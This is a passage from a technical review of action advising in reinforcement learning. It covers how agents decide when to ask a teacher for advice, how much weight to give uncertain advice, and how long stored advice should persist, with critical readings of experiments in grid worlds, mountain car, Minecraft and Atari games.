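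Over 200 repetitions, RCMP and importance advising tied for the best performance, but RCMP used less advice and stopped asking before its budget ran out. Importance advising used its whole budget because the teacher can still rate a state as important long after the learner has mastered it. In the arcade game Pong, with a threshold of 0.1 and a trained agent as teacher, RCMP outperformed all the alternatives and again used less advice. The evidence from Pong is weaker because it comes from 20 repetitions and the plotted error bands cover only 60% confidence.

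The teacher was excellent in both tests. RCMP assumes that the teacher does much better than chance and does not estimate the teacher's consistency, so the agent follows whatever advice it receives after asking. A bad teacher would have the most influence in the situations where the agent is least able to detect bad advice.

Averaging uncertainty over all actions can also trigger a request for advice because of an action the agent would never choose. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this by checking only the action the driving agent intends to take.

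### Each measure needs its own threshold

*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, Das and colleagues, 2022) estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout instead of multiple heads. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, so passing the same state through the network 100 times gives 100 slightly different sets of Q-values. Their variance replaces the variance across heads. Dropout in the agent's own network would add noise to already noisy learning, so Sahir and colleagues trained a second network on the same data only to measure uncertainty. They also adapted the threshold to the uncertainty values the agent had already seen. To their surprise, the approach did not outperform the best existing method for reusing advice when they tested it on five Atari games.

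*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measures unfamiliarity more directly. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first network's output in the states the agent visits. The prediction error is small in familiar states and large in new ones.

Agents can ask for very different amounts of advice depending on which of these measures they use. *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022) compared dropout with an ensemble, which uses several separate networks instead of heads, and allowed each agent up to 2,000 pieces of advice. Both agents used a threshold of 0.3 in Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After 30 episodes, the ensemble agent had asked for advice about once on average, while the dropout agent had used all 2,000 pieces.

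The uncertainty from dropout also rose during training, although epistemic uncertainty should fall. A likely reason is that Q-values grow as the agent learns to balance the pole for longer, and variance grows with the square of the values. Multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, so a threshold such as 0.11 applies only to one reward scale.

Nuttall's third measure, a variance network, is harder to reconcile with the theory. The network learns to predict how noisy its own targets are, so in principle it measures aleatoric uncertainty, which advice cannot reduce. Yet it significantly outperformed the other two measures on Cartpole and on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, and roughly matched the ensemble on two more tasks. Cartpole's physics are not random once an episode has begun, so the network was probably responding to changes in its targets as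 the agent learned, which are a sign of inexperience.

None of the three measures gave well-calibrated estimates of the Q-values. A well-calibrated measure's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, but these measures mostly understated the uncertainty. A poorly calibrated measure can still be useful if it ranks states correctly by uncertainty, but the designer then has to find a suitable threshold for every combination of task and measure. Nuttall tried raising the threshold automatically as the agent's rewards improved, and this cut requests by a third for dropout on Cartpole.

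### When the teacher is unsure

Teachers can be uncertain too. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the teachers are other agents, and each gives advice only when the learner's state is familiar to it. This prevents some bad advice but also loses what a partly confident teacher knows. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) keeps such advice and gives it less weight.

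Each piece of advice is an opinion with three parts that sum to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. This distinguishes a teacher who knows the chances are even from one who has no idea, whereas a probability of 0.5 could mean either. The teacher rates a grid square from −2 to +2, and the rating determines how the remaining 1 − u divides between belief and disbelief. At u = 0.5, a rating of −2 gives b = 0 and d = 0.5.

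The method then combines, or fuses, this opinion with the agent's probability p of taking an action that leads to the square. Dagenais and David treat p as an opinion with no uncertainty. Their fusion rule then simplifies to multiplying the action's odds, p/(1 − p), by

$$\frac{b+u}{d+u}$$

Suppose the square is a hole and the agent has a 0.25 chance of moving into it, or odds of 1/3. A rating of −2 at u = 0.5 halves the odds to 1/6, so the probability falls to about 0.14. Rescaling the four actions' probabilities to sum to 1 makes it 0.16 and raises each of the others to 0.28. The multiplier works much like C/(1 − C) in Policy Shaping, but it applies to a single piece of advice rather than to the teacher.

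At u = 0.6, the strongest recommendation raises a probability of 25% to about 32%, and the strongest warning lowers it to 18%. At u = 0.8, the figures are 28% and 22%, so the advice has little effect. At u = 0, a warning reduces the probability to zero. Assuming a perfectly consistent teacher in Policy Shaping carries the same danger.

Dagenais and David tested this on a simulated frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, a fifth of them holes. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so its total over 10,000 episodes is its number of successes. It received all its advice before training, either from a program or from a person who rated only a few squares. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) rebuilt the method as a tool for software engineers and repeated the test on a lake of the same size.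 The table gives average totals over 30 runs.

| Teacher and squares rated | 2024, u = 0.6 | 2024, u = 0.8 | 2025, u = 0.6 | 2025, u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, all squares | 2,752 | 1,454 | 5,094 | 1,503 |
| Program, holes and goal only | 2,089 | 878 | 2,178 | 524 |
| Person, 10% of squares | 2,738 | 1,908 | 3,489 | 1,126 |
| Person, 5% of squares | 1,360 | 629 | 2,247 | 1,109 |
| No advice | 607 | 607 | 698 | 698 |

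Almost every advised agent did better than the unadvised one, and the 2024 paper concludes that even uncertain advice improves performance. Significance tests in the 2025 paper weaken that conclusion. Advice helped significantly at uncertainties up to 0.4, but no difference from the unadvised agent was statistically significant at 0.6 or above. If a difference as large as 5,094 against 698 is not significant over 30 runs, the results must have varied enormously between runs. That is plausible when the only reward is at the goal, since an agent that finds it early can collect thousands of points and one that never finds it gets none.

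A more basic limitation is that the experimenters set the uncertainty themselves, while the advice stayed just as good. The program knew the whole map, and so did the person in the 2025 study, who was one of its two authors. The experiments therefore show that an agent benefits less when it gives less weight to a well-informed teacher, which is unsurprising. The reason to discount uncertain advice is that it is more likely to be wrong, so a test of discounting needs a teacher who makes more mistakes when less sure.

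Another experiment in the 2024 paper comes somewhat closer. Two people each rated 10% of the squares from opposite corners of the lake, and the uncertainty assigned to their advice rose with a square's distance from them. The agent reached the goal 7,552 times when they stood at the start and the goal, and 4,925 times when they stood at the other two corners. Dagenais and David recommend calculating uncertainty from distance because people may struggle to express it as a number, though distance is only a proxy for how often a person is wrong.

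Plisnier and colleagues tested advice that was partly wrong. They trained an agent to cross a grid of five rooms, moved two of the doors, and used the old agent's policy to advise a new agent. To soften the advice, they added 1 to each of the old agent's action probabilities. The old agent's preferred action had a probability close to 1, so it got a weight of about 2 and the others about 1. Where the advice was wrong, the new agent's own policy only had to make the right action more than twice as probable as the advised one for the agent to become more likely to take it.

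The new agent, which used the old agent's knowledge as soft advice, learned much faster than one that started from scratch. When Plisnier and colleagues instead let the old agent continue training in the changed grid, its existing policy was a handicap, and it had great difficulty adjusting.

Plisnier and colleagues believe this reflects a general property of policy-gradient methods: the more evenly advice spreads its probability over the actions, the more easily the agent learns to ignore it. Arithmetic supports this, because the agent would need a preference of more than 100 to 1 to overcome advice weighted 100 to 1. But they used only one level of softness in this test, and they chose it knowing that some of the advice would be wrong.

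## Simulated teachers: how long advice should last when states can be listed

An agent that can list its states can make advice last by following an instruction for several steps, or by storing it with the state and following it again on later visits. Newtonian Action Advice does both, and its stored advice never expires. Bignold and colleagues' agents only store advice, and they follow it less and less as training goes on. Each approach did well in its inventors' simulations, but with importantly different simulated teachers, since one was never wrong and the other made mistakes and never corrected them.

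### How Newtonian Action Advice works

Krening based the method on the idea that a moving object keeps moving until a force acts on it. An instruction is the force, and its effect lasts until friction ends it. The agent learns by Bayesian Q-learning, though the method could use another reinforcement learning algorithm.

The agent keeps a dictionary that pairs states with advised actions. On each step it chooses its action as follows:

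1. If the teacher gives an instruction, the agent obeys at once. It writes the instruction into the dictionary for the current state, replacing any older entry.
2. If an earlier instruction is still in force, the agent repeats that action. It also writes the action into the dictionary for the current state, but only if that state has no entry yet.
3. Once the agent has followed an instruction for S steps, including the first, the instruction lapses.
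4. When no instruction is in force, the agent looks up its current state in the dictionary and obeys any entry it finds.
5. If it finds no entry, it lets Bayesian Q-learning choose.

After every move, the agent updates its Q-values as usual, whether or not the move came from advice.

Suppose a person says "right" when the robot is in the third column of an empty row, and S is 5. The robot moves to the eighth column and stores "right" in its dictionary for columns three to seven, so one word has fixed its behaviour in five squares. If it wanders into column five the next day, it follows the stored entries and moves right until it reaches column eight. If the person later says "down" in column six, the robot replaces that column's entry and continues down, filling in any empty entries below.

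The published pseudocode does not restart the count when a new instruction interrupts an old one, so if the person said "down" after three steps of "right", the robot would go down for only two steps. This is probably an oversight, because Krening describes S as the number of steps each piece of advice should persist.

### Setting the friction

Lower friction means a larger S. Krening calculates it from the time Δt, in seconds, that the designer would like to pass between instructions, and the number of steps U that the agent takes per second:

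$$S = \Delta t \times U$$

Krening suggests starting with a Δt of 2 to 8 seconds. For a robot that makes two moves per second, this gives an S of 4 to 16 steps. A person who wants to speak to this robot every three seconds needs an S of 6. Advice must last at least one step, and Krening recommends at least half a second because a person might not notice a shorter effect. If an instruction is for a longer action, such as going through a door, the designer can instead calculate S by multiplying the desired number of actions between instructions by the average number of steps per action.

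The formula sets the duration by how often a person should have to speak. It leaves out the agent's confidence and the teacher's consistency, so a careful teacher and a careless one get the same S. It also leaves out the size of the room. A robot that makes two moves per second can cross a ten-square row in nine moves, so if "right" lasted 8 seconds, the robot would spend at least seven moves pushing against the wall.

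### Perfect routes and repeated collisions

Krening tested the method in Radiation World, a game in which the agent must find an injured person and bring them to an exit while avoiding a radiation leak. In the first simulation, the teacher had a recommendation for every square and each instruction lasted one step. The advised agent learned in far fewer episodes than an unadvised one, and its results improved as the teacher's availability rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%.

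If the agent never forgets advice, a teacher who speaks on only 20% of visits soon covers most of the squares the agent visits often. The chance that a square has stored advice after n visits is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 67% after five visits and 89% after ten. This helps explain why Newtonian Action Advice with 20% availability learned faster than Policy Shaping with 98%. For Policy Shaping, the simulated teacher turned the same recommendations into critique, praising the agent when it took the recommended action and criticising it otherwise.

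That comparison favoured Newtonian Action Advice. The teacher was never wrong, so obeying it permanently did no harm, and Policy Shaping's ability to override bad critique didn't help. Critique also carries less information than an instruction. Krening cautions that neither method is certain to do better with real people, because the result depends on what they choose to say.

The preprint also describes the simulated teacher with an inequality that seems to be reversed. Taken literally, it would mean that the teacher gave advice on 80% of steps at the 20% setting and on 2% at the 98% setting, which would reverse the comparison with Policy Shaping. A misprint is much more likely, because the agent's results improved as the stated availability rose.

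Two further simulations used an S of 5 and very little advice. The shortest route in Radiation World is five steps down and five steps right, and passes next to the radiation. With the instructions "down" and "right", the agent finished in 10 steps with a reward of 102 from the first episode on. With four instructions (right, down, left, and right again after reaching the injured person), it kept away from the radiation and finished in 12 steps with a reward of 100.

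The agent stuck to the lower-scoring detour because its advice never fades. But these runs demonstrate control more than learning, because the advice determined every move. The value of S also suited the map's five-step stretches. With an S of 3, the agent would have had to choose its own moves for the last two squares of each stretch.

Low friction did worse when the teacher gave advice at random moments. Krening reused the teacher that had a recommendation for every square, set its availability to 20%, and compared an S of 5 with an S of 1. The agent with the longer-lasting advice did better at first, but in later episodes it earned less reward and took more steps.

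Krening traced the loss to collisions with walls. Suppose the teacher says "right" when the agent is two squares from a wall. The agent reaches the wall with three steps of the instruction left, tries to move right, and stores "right" for the square beside the wall. When the instruction expires, the agent looks up that square and tries to move right again. Its Q-values reflect the penalty for each collision, but the agent follows the dictionary over its Q-values, so it stays there until the teacher speaks again.

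The pseudocode implies another cause, which Krening does not discuss. An instruction still in force overrides the dictionary, even where the dictionary holds the correct move. If the teacher says "right" one square before a turning, the agent goes past the turning and may hit a wall. A teacher who speaks on a random fifth of steps will keep causing such errors, so correcting the dictionary would not eliminate every error.

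Krening replies that a person would not teach like this. Someone who saw the agent banging into a wall would quickly give another instruction, and people who give little advice tend to save it for important moments, such as a corner. On this view, the problem was the simulated teacher, and researchers who relied on it might have wrongly rejected low friction. The reply is plausible for an attentive teacher, and participants in Krening's later 24-person trial did prefer the method to Policy Shaping. But it does not apply to a teacher who has left the room. The agent could partly protect itself by cancelling an instruction, and deleting the entry, whenever a move fails to change its position.

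### Letting stored advice fade

Krening considered having the agent follow stored advice only some of the time, which would let it explore, but rejected the idea because people became more frustrated when the agent seemed to ignore them. Bignold and colleagues accepted this drawback because they wanted an agent that could recover from wrong advice without further help.

Their method, probabilistic policy reuse, comes from work on transferring knowledge between tasks. In *Exploration and Policy Reuse*, Fernández and Veloso (2005) had a robot learn to reach a new goal in an office while partly following its policy for an old goal. The robot followed the old policy with probability 1 at the start of each episode and multiplied this probability by 0.95 after every step, so it fell to about one half after 14 steps. Because the probability returned to 1 with each new episode, the robot kept following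 the old policy at the start of every episode, however long training lasted.

This worked very well when the old goal had a similar solution. When the goals were very different, the robot earned less reward during training than when it learned from scratch. But the robot used Q-learning, which can learn good values while following a poor policy. When Fernández and Veloso tested it without the old policy after 2,000 episodes, it did about as well as robots that had learned from scratch, though its results varied more between runs.

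Bignold and colleagues replaced the old policy with stored advice and let its influence fall between episodes instead of between steps. Their agent always follows new advice. When it returns to an advised state and the teacher is silent, it follows the stored advice with a reuse probability of 80% and otherwise uses epsilon-greedy exploration. The paper states that the reuse probability "decreases by 5% each episode", which could mean two things:

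| Episodes completed | Subtract 5 percentage points | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 76% |
| 8 | 40% | 53% |
| 16 | 0% | 35% |
| 55 | 0% | 5% |

The two versions are almost the same at first, but the difference matters if some of the advice is wrong. After 16 episodes, subtraction has removed all stored advice, whereas multiplication leaves the agent following it on about a third of its visits. Liang and Cruz keep the starting value of 80% in their newer method but slow the decay so the agent can use advice for longer.

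### Always obeying a teacher who is usually right

Bignold and colleagues tested fading in mountain car, a standard task in which a car starts near the bottom of a valley and must reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it has to build momentum by driving up the opposite slope first. They divided the car's position and velocity into 20 ranges each, which gives 400 states. The car can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing, and it loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top or 1,000 steps have passed. They ran each agent 100 times.

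One experiment compared an unassisted Q-learner with two agents that stored advice, on a task that required building momentum to climb a hill. One advised agent always obeyed stored advice, and the other followed it with a probability that faded over time. The simulated teacher was right about 95% of the time and available on about 47% of steps, rates taken from an earlier trial with people. Both advised agents did better than the unassisted one from the start. But as wrong advice accumulated, the agent that always obeyed got worse, until it could no longer build enough momentum to climb the hill. The agent that gradually stopped following stored advice stayed ahead of both others.

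A small number of mistakes was enough to strand the car. In a related experiment, an agent with the same teacher and fading reuse collected about 255 pieces of advice on average, of which about 13 would be wrong at that accuracy. The car can coast through a few states where the advice is wrong, but if it keeps returning to the same ones at low speed, it can lose its momentum there every time.

This seems to conflict with Krening's simulations, where permanent obedience produced a perfect route. The results differ partly because Krening's teacher made no mistakes, and partly because Bignold and colleagues' simulated teacher gave no further advice for a state once the agent had stored some, so wrong entries were never corrected. If this teacher had kept advising and the agent had replaced old entries, about 5% of them would still have been wrong at any given time, but not always the same ones,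 and the car would probably have escaped. The experiment is therefore good evidence against always obeying a teacher who never revises advice, but weaker evidence against always obeying one who does.

### Why storage magnifies mistakes

Bignold and colleagues also compared agents that stored advice with agents that used it once, this time with three simulated teachers. With a perfect teacher who was always available, both agents learned equally fast. With a second teacher, who was 95% accurate, the agent that stored advice learned almost immediately, while the single-use agent was slower but still faster than the unassisted one. The third teacher had half the second's accuracy and availability, about 47% and 24%, and the agent that stored its advice did worse than the single-use agent.

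The reason is that storage makes the agent follow both right and wrong advice more often. The less accurate teacher's advice is wrong about 53% of the time. In a state where this teacher has already given advice, an agent without storage receives and follows new advice on about 24% of visits, so it takes a wrong advised action on about 12% of its steps there (0.24 × 0.53). With storage, it follows advice on 80% of visits at the start of training, which raises that share to about 42% (0.80 × 0.53). The table gives the same calculation for both imperfect teachers, as shares of steps in advised states.

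| Teacher | Right advice, used once | Right advice, stored | Wrong advice, used once | Wrong advice, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, 47% available | 45% | 76% | 2% | 4% |
| 47% accurate, 24% available | 11% | 38% | 12% | 42% |

Storing advice multiplies right and wrong advice by the same factor, 0.8 divided by the teacher's availability. This factor is about 1.7 for the more accurate teacher and 3.4 for the less accurate one. Storage therefore has the largest effect, good or bad, with teachers who rarely give advice.

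Storage also changes how the mistakes are spread across states, which the averages don't show. Without storage, the simulated teacher gives new advice on every visit, which may be right or wrong, so the agent will eventually hear the right advice in every state it visits often enough. With storage, the agent keeps the first advice it receives in a state, so in about half of the advised states it starts with a wrong recommendation and follows it four times out of five.

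Even advice that is right 47% of the time generally beats choosing at random among three actions, so the harm comes from continuing to follow it after the agent could have learned something better.

The experiment may overstate the advantage of storing good advice, because all the agents started with Q-values of zero. Zero is optimistic in mountain car, where the agent loses a point at every step, so the single-use agent is discouraged from repeating even good advice, while an agent that stores advice repeats it regardless. Pessimistic starting values would make the comparison fairer.

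The agent that stored critique from the simulated critic learned faster than the unassisted agent, even though the critic was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Bignold and colleagues point out that fading lets the agent eventually disregard wrong critique. That could explain why the critique did no lasting harm, but it doesn't explain why the critique helped.

### How much work storage saves the teacher

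Storage cut the average number of interactions per experiment from 134,590 to 255 with the 95% accurate teacher, and from 54,083 to 253 with the perfect teacher.

Part of this saving comes from the experiment's design. The simulated teacher never repeated advice that the agent had stored, so it could give advice at most 400 times, once for each state. The single-use agent's teacher kept advising on about half of all steps, even after the agent had learned the task. A person would probably have stopped much earlier, so 134,590 is an unrealistic baseline for measuring the benefit.

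A person also could not follow the simulated teacher's rule, because nobody watching the car can tell which of the 400 combinations of position and velocity it is in. The agent could enforce the rule by ignoring further advice for a state it has stored, but then it would reject corrections as well as repetitions, removing the protection Krening's method relies on.

### The best duration varies between tasks

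Bignold and colleagues reduce the reuse probability for all advice together, so advice from episode 15 fades as quickly as advice from episode 1, although the agent has used the newer advice less. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) instead give each piece of advice its own lifetime and compare three ways of ending it.

The simplest rule lets the agent reuse each piece of advice a fixed number of times. Another rule starts with a reuse probability of 1 and multiplies it by a constant ρ each time the agent follows the advice. The probability falls to about half after three uses if ρ = 0.8 and after 69 uses if ρ = 0.99. New advice for the same state replaces the old advice and resets the count or the probability.

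Under the remaining rule, the agent keeps a piece of advice only if following it raises the Q-value of the advised action by more than a set threshold. However, a rising Q-value means only that the action turned out better than the agent expected. In mountain car, where values start at zero and each step gives a reward of -1, even perfect advice would lower the Q-value on its first use, and the agent would discard it. If the starting values were very low, bad advice could raise the Q-value, and the agent would keep it. Zhu and colleagues also note that a single noisy outcome can mislead the agent.

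They tested these rules in three games. In a version of Mario, a trained agent taught a beginner. In a pursuit game, four predators advised one another while learning to surround a prey, and in simulated robot soccer, three attackers also advised one another while learning. The comparison agent without storage used each piece of advice once. The table gives results at the end of training for the rule with a decaying reuse probability, and shows the value of ρ in brackets.

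| Game and measure | No advice | Advice used once | Fastest decay | Medium decay | Slowest decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, reward | 1,516 | 1,388 | 1,654 (0.8) | 1,644 (0.9) | 1,540 (0.99) |
| Pursuit, steps to catch the prey | 315 | 297 | 242 (0.9) | 206 (0.99) | 240 (0.999) |
| Soccer, attempts that end in a goal | 74.1% | 75.3% | 77.0% (0.6) | 79.1% (0.8) | 71.5% (0.99) |

A ρ of 0.99 gave the best result in the pursuit game but the worst in soccer, where it did worse than no advice. No single duration suited all three games, and the designers found good settings by trying several.

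Mario also shows a trade-off between early and late performance. In the first episode, the agent with ρ = 0.99 scored 1,722, the agent with ρ = 0.8 scored 920, and the unadvised agent scored −413. By the end, the agent with ρ = 0.8 was ahead of the one with ρ = 0.99. Similarly, when the number of reuses was fixed, 100 reuses gave a better first episode than 5 but a lower final reward. The order of Krening's agents with an S of 5 and an S of 1 also reversed, although there the advice lasted over consecutive steps rather than repeated visits. Longer-lasting advice gives an agent a better start but less opportunity to correct or improve on the teacher.

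The trained Mario teacher was good but not necessarily optimal, so this drawback can arise even when the teacher makes few obvious mistakes. The designer of a robot that must be useful on its first day might reasonably accept a lower final score, but the designer of a simulated agent with plenty of time to train has less reason to.

### Storing a rule instead of a state

When advice is stored by state, the teacher must still give a separate piece of advice for nearly every state that matters. Bignold and colleagues reduced the amount of advice needed by letting the teacher attach a condition to the advice. The agent then applies the advice in every state that meets the condition, including states it has never visited.

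Rules can contradict each other, and a teacher may not remember all the earlier ones. Bignold and colleagues handled this with ripple-down rules, a method for building a decision tree one correction at a time. Each node holds a condition, a recommended action and a cornerstone case, the state that led the teacher to create the rule.

Suppose the teacher gave the robot the rule "if there is a shelf on the left, go right" in an open part of the room. Later, the robot is in a square with a shelf on the left and a wall on the right, and it is about to go right. The teacher disagrees. The robot shows the teacher the current square beside the cornerstone case, and the teacher picks out the wall as the difference that matters. The teacher then adds "if there is a wall on the right, go up". The robot attaches this beneath the old rule as an exception, so it goes up when both conditions hold and still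 goes right when there is only a shelf.

The correction therefore leaves the old rule unchanged wherever the exception does not apply, and the teacher only has to compare two situations instead of understanding the whole tree. The agent follows the rules with a probability that starts at 80% and fades as before, so it can eventually abandon a bad rule even if nobody corrects it.

In mountain car, two rules cover every state: accelerate right if the car is moving right, and otherwise accelerate left. An agent given these rules performed about as well as one advised state by state, but needed an average of 2 interactions instead of 254. Bignold and colleagues also tried teachers with partial knowledge. Using rules reduced the number of interactions from 227 to 3 for a teacher who knew only the left slope, and from 139 to 3 for one who knew only its lower half.

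They then tested a simulated car with eight collision sensors and nine possible speeds, which gives 2,304 states. On each step the car earned a reward equal to its current speed, and it lost 100 points for a collision. The teacher's two rules were to turn left if there was an obstacle on the right and right if there was one on the left. This advice prevents crashes but ignores speed, so it is useful but not optimal. Both kinds of advice led to better results than no advice and differed little from each other, but the rules took 2 interactions instead of 232.

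These counts treat a whole rule and a single recommendation as one interaction each, although a rule takes more thought. Bignold and colleagues did not measure how much time or effort either takes. In mountain car, the rules would still save time unless each took more than 127 times as long as a recommendation, so they probably do save time there. But the researchers chose this task partly because it takes very few rules to solve, and they wrote the rules into the simulated teacher in advance. A person would have to work out the rules first, and a harder task might need many more exceptions.

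The car experiment also tested only incomplete advice, not a seriously mistaken rule. Such a rule could do more damage than a single mistaken recommendation because it applies in more states.

In one case, agents given good advice ended up worse than the unassisted agent. This happened with both kinds of advice when the mountain car teacher knew only what to do on the valley floor. Bignold and colleagues suggest that the reuse probability fell too slowly, so the agents kept following the advice when they should have relied on their own learning. This explanation is more plausible if they multiplied the probability by 0.95, since subtraction would have ended all reuse after 16 episodes.

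Slow fading cannot be the whole explanation, because following correct advice for longer should not make an agent worse. The advice may have been correct only as part of a complete strategy. Accelerating in the direction of travel on the valley floor works well if the car also does so on the slopes, but these agents had to learn what to do on the slopes on their own. Until they had, a different move on the valley floor may have worked better for them, and the stored advice kept them from trying it.

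## Simulated teachers: reusing advice when states cannot be listed

An agent that stores advice in a dictionary can reuse it only when it returns to exactly the same state. That was possible in mountain car, which Bignold and colleagues divided into 400 states, using 20 ranges for each of the two numbers that describe a state. Cart pole, the pole-balancing task, uses four numbers, so the same division would give 160,000 states. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, uses 105, and the number of states would have 137 digits.

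### Why exact matches disappear

Liang and Cruz tried a dictionary without dividing the states first. Although their teacher gave advice on half of all steps, agents reused advice from the dictionary an average of only 18 times in cart pole and once in Inverted Pendulum, a similar task in which the agent also chooses how hard to push. They never reused it in Ant, or in a version of Ant that hides the robot's velocity. Agents that stored advice by groups of similar states reused it between 5,892 and 141,952 times in the same four tasks.

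The failure is easy to overlook because the agent still follows and stores new advice. But it never finds a stored entry, so it behaves like an agent that uses each piece of advice once.

Exact matches can occur even when inputs are large. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built an agent that records the best total reward it has obtained from each action in each state. In five Atari games, between about 10% and 60% of the agent's state-action pairs exactly matched a stored one. Matches were likely in these games because moves have no random effects, each episode begins from one of thirty positions, and the agent was designed to repeat whatever had worked before. In Labyrinth, a three-dimensional maze where the agent starts at a random place facing a random direction, the share was below 0.1%.

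A robot with a camera is closer to Labyrinth, because nearly every pixel can change if the robot stops a centimetre further back or the light changes.

Exploration research ran into the same problem, because many methods reward an agent for visiting states it has rarely seen. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that in large tasks the visit count for a state is almost always zero. They replace it with a "pseudo-count" from a model that estimates how likely each image is. If seeing an image once sharply raises the model's estimate for it, the pseudo-count is low and the agent treats the image as new. The pseudo-count measures how familiar a state is, but an agent with stored advice also needs to know which earlier state the current one resembles.

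Blundell and colleagues estimated the value of a state with no exact match by averaging the values of the most similar stored states, using 11 in Atari and 50 in Labyrinth. Their agent quickly learned to collect apples in Labyrinth, although a conventional deep learning agent eventually overtook it. Memory can therefore work even when states do not repeat exactly, if the agent has a good measure of similarity. Comparing raw pixels may be a poor measure, since lighting and wall textures can change most of an image without changing the right move.

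### Carrying an instruction through a maze

Newtonian Action Advice reuses advice through a dictionary and a push. The dictionary requires the agent to recognise a state. The push makes the agent repeat an instruction for a set number of steps, so it works whatever the agent sees. Frazier and Riedl combined the push with a DQN in Minecraft, and their description of the new agent does not include a dictionary.

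The experiment tested whether advice helps with perceptual aliasing, where different places look alike. A network gives similar images similar Q-values, even if the right moves differ. Besides the high walls and the hedge corridor, the map of 20 by 20 blocks had three coloured buildings and a motionless character, which were easier to recognise. The agent's goal was to reach the character, for which it earned 15,000 points. It also earned 1,500 points at each end of the corridor and lost half a point per action. The network received the last 50 frames, so it had some record of how the agent had reached its current position.

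Repeating advice is harder in Minecraft than in a grid. The agent could walk forward, turn left, turn right or turn around, so if it repeated "turn left" it would spin on the spot. Frazier and Riedl's teacher therefore gave compass directions. If the agent is facing east and receives the advice "north", it turns left and then walks forward for the number of steps set by the friction. They chose two steps, which they call very conservative.

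The agent consulted this advice only when Lin and colleagues' formula gave a low enough confidence. The comparison agent, Feedback Arbitration, used the same formula and the same kind of network but did not repeat advice. The comparison is therefore a fairly well-controlled test of persistence, though a compass direction may have given the agent more information than a single recommended action.

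Krening's original agent had no such check. Frazier and Riedl write that it weighed advice against its confidence in its Q-table and discounted older advice with a decay function, which they left out. Krening's 2018 preprint shows neither feature. Both may come from another version of the method, but the preprint's results are not evidence for them.

The simulated teacher gave advice on 5% or 1% of steps, and its advice was either always accurate or random half the time. Frazier and Riedl trained each agent for at least 250 episodes under each of the four combinations and repeated this at least five times. Both advised agents learned much faster than an unadvised DQN, even though the DQN had 1,500 actions per episode instead of 1,000. More frequent and more accurate advice helped more, and even the less accurate teacher was better than none. Newtonian Action Advice learned faster than Feedback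 Arbitration, and the difference was clear when advice was both frequent and accurate.

When advice was frequent, the two agents used it about equally often: 73 times per episode for Newtonian Action Advice and 76 for Feedback Arbitration. An episode of 1,000 actions with advice on 5% of them would include only about 50 pieces of advice, so these figures presumably count repeated use of the same piece. Across all conditions, the averages were 57 for Newtonian Action Advice and 42 for Feedback Arbitration. If each condition counts equally, this implies about 41 and 8 uses, respectively, when advice was rare. Persistence therefore seems to have affected the use of advice most when the teacher gave little of it.

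Frazier and Riedl also made heatmaps of where each agent spent its time during training. The unadvised agent lingered near the start and in the first half of the corridor, often moving along the hedges. The Feedback Arbitration agent showed a similar pattern but did learn the task. The Newtonian Action Advice agent spread its visits more evenly through the corridor and spent less time at walls and more near the goal. Frazier and Riedl suggest that the repeated instruction served as a memory aid, because it carried the agent past places its network could not tell apart.

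This is plausible, but the heatmaps cannot establish it. They add up visits over all of training, and an agent that learns the route sooner, for whatever reason, will spend less time stuck in the corridor. Frazier and Riedl also tested only one friction setting, so their results do not show whether a longer push would have helped the agent or sent it into hedges.

### Training a network to copy the teacher

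The push ends after two steps, and an agent without a dictionary has to hear the same advice again in the next episode. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by training a second network to predict what the teacher would recommend. The method works as follows:

1. The agent asks for advice on every step until it has used up its budget of 10,000 pieces, about 0.3% of its 3 million training steps.
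2. The second network trains on the 10,000 pairs of image and advised action until it can predict the action from the image. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest way of learning to imitate.
3. On a later step, the agent uses dropout to measure this network's uncertainty about the current image. A low variance suggests that the image resembles one the teacher gave advice on.
4. If the variance is below 0.01, the agent may take the predicted action. It does so only on steps when it would otherwise have moved at random, and only in a randomly chosen half of episodes.

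Da Silva and colleagues used a similar kind of uncertainty to estimate whether the agent had learned what to do, but here it is used to estimate whether the teacher has already covered a situation. The agent gets no help from the copy in unfamiliar situations, which is sensible because the copy's advice would also be a guess.

Reusing advice only in place of random moves also limits the damage from a bad copy, because a wrong prediction replaces a move that was probably wrong anyway. The reused advice fades without a separate schedule, as the share of random moves falls from 100% to 1% over 500,000 steps.

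The teacher was a trained DQN agent, and the tests used three Atari games. To make exact repetition less likely, the experimenters began each game with a random wait and made the game repeat the agent's last action a quarter of the time. The table gives average final scores over three runs. Its last column shows how often the copied advice matched what the teacher would have advised.

| Game | No advice | Advice used once | Advice reused | Number of reuses | Match with teacher |
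|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 67,198 | 54% |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 104,770 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 72,581 | 68% |

The agent reused its 10,000 pieces of advice about seven to ten times. A more accurate copy did not bring a larger benefit. The copy was most accurate in Freeway, but reuse added little there because using the advice once had already brought most of the improvement. In Enduro, the copy was wrong nearly half the time. Reuse barely changed the final score, but the area under the learning curve, a measure of learning speed, was 27% larger than with advice used once.

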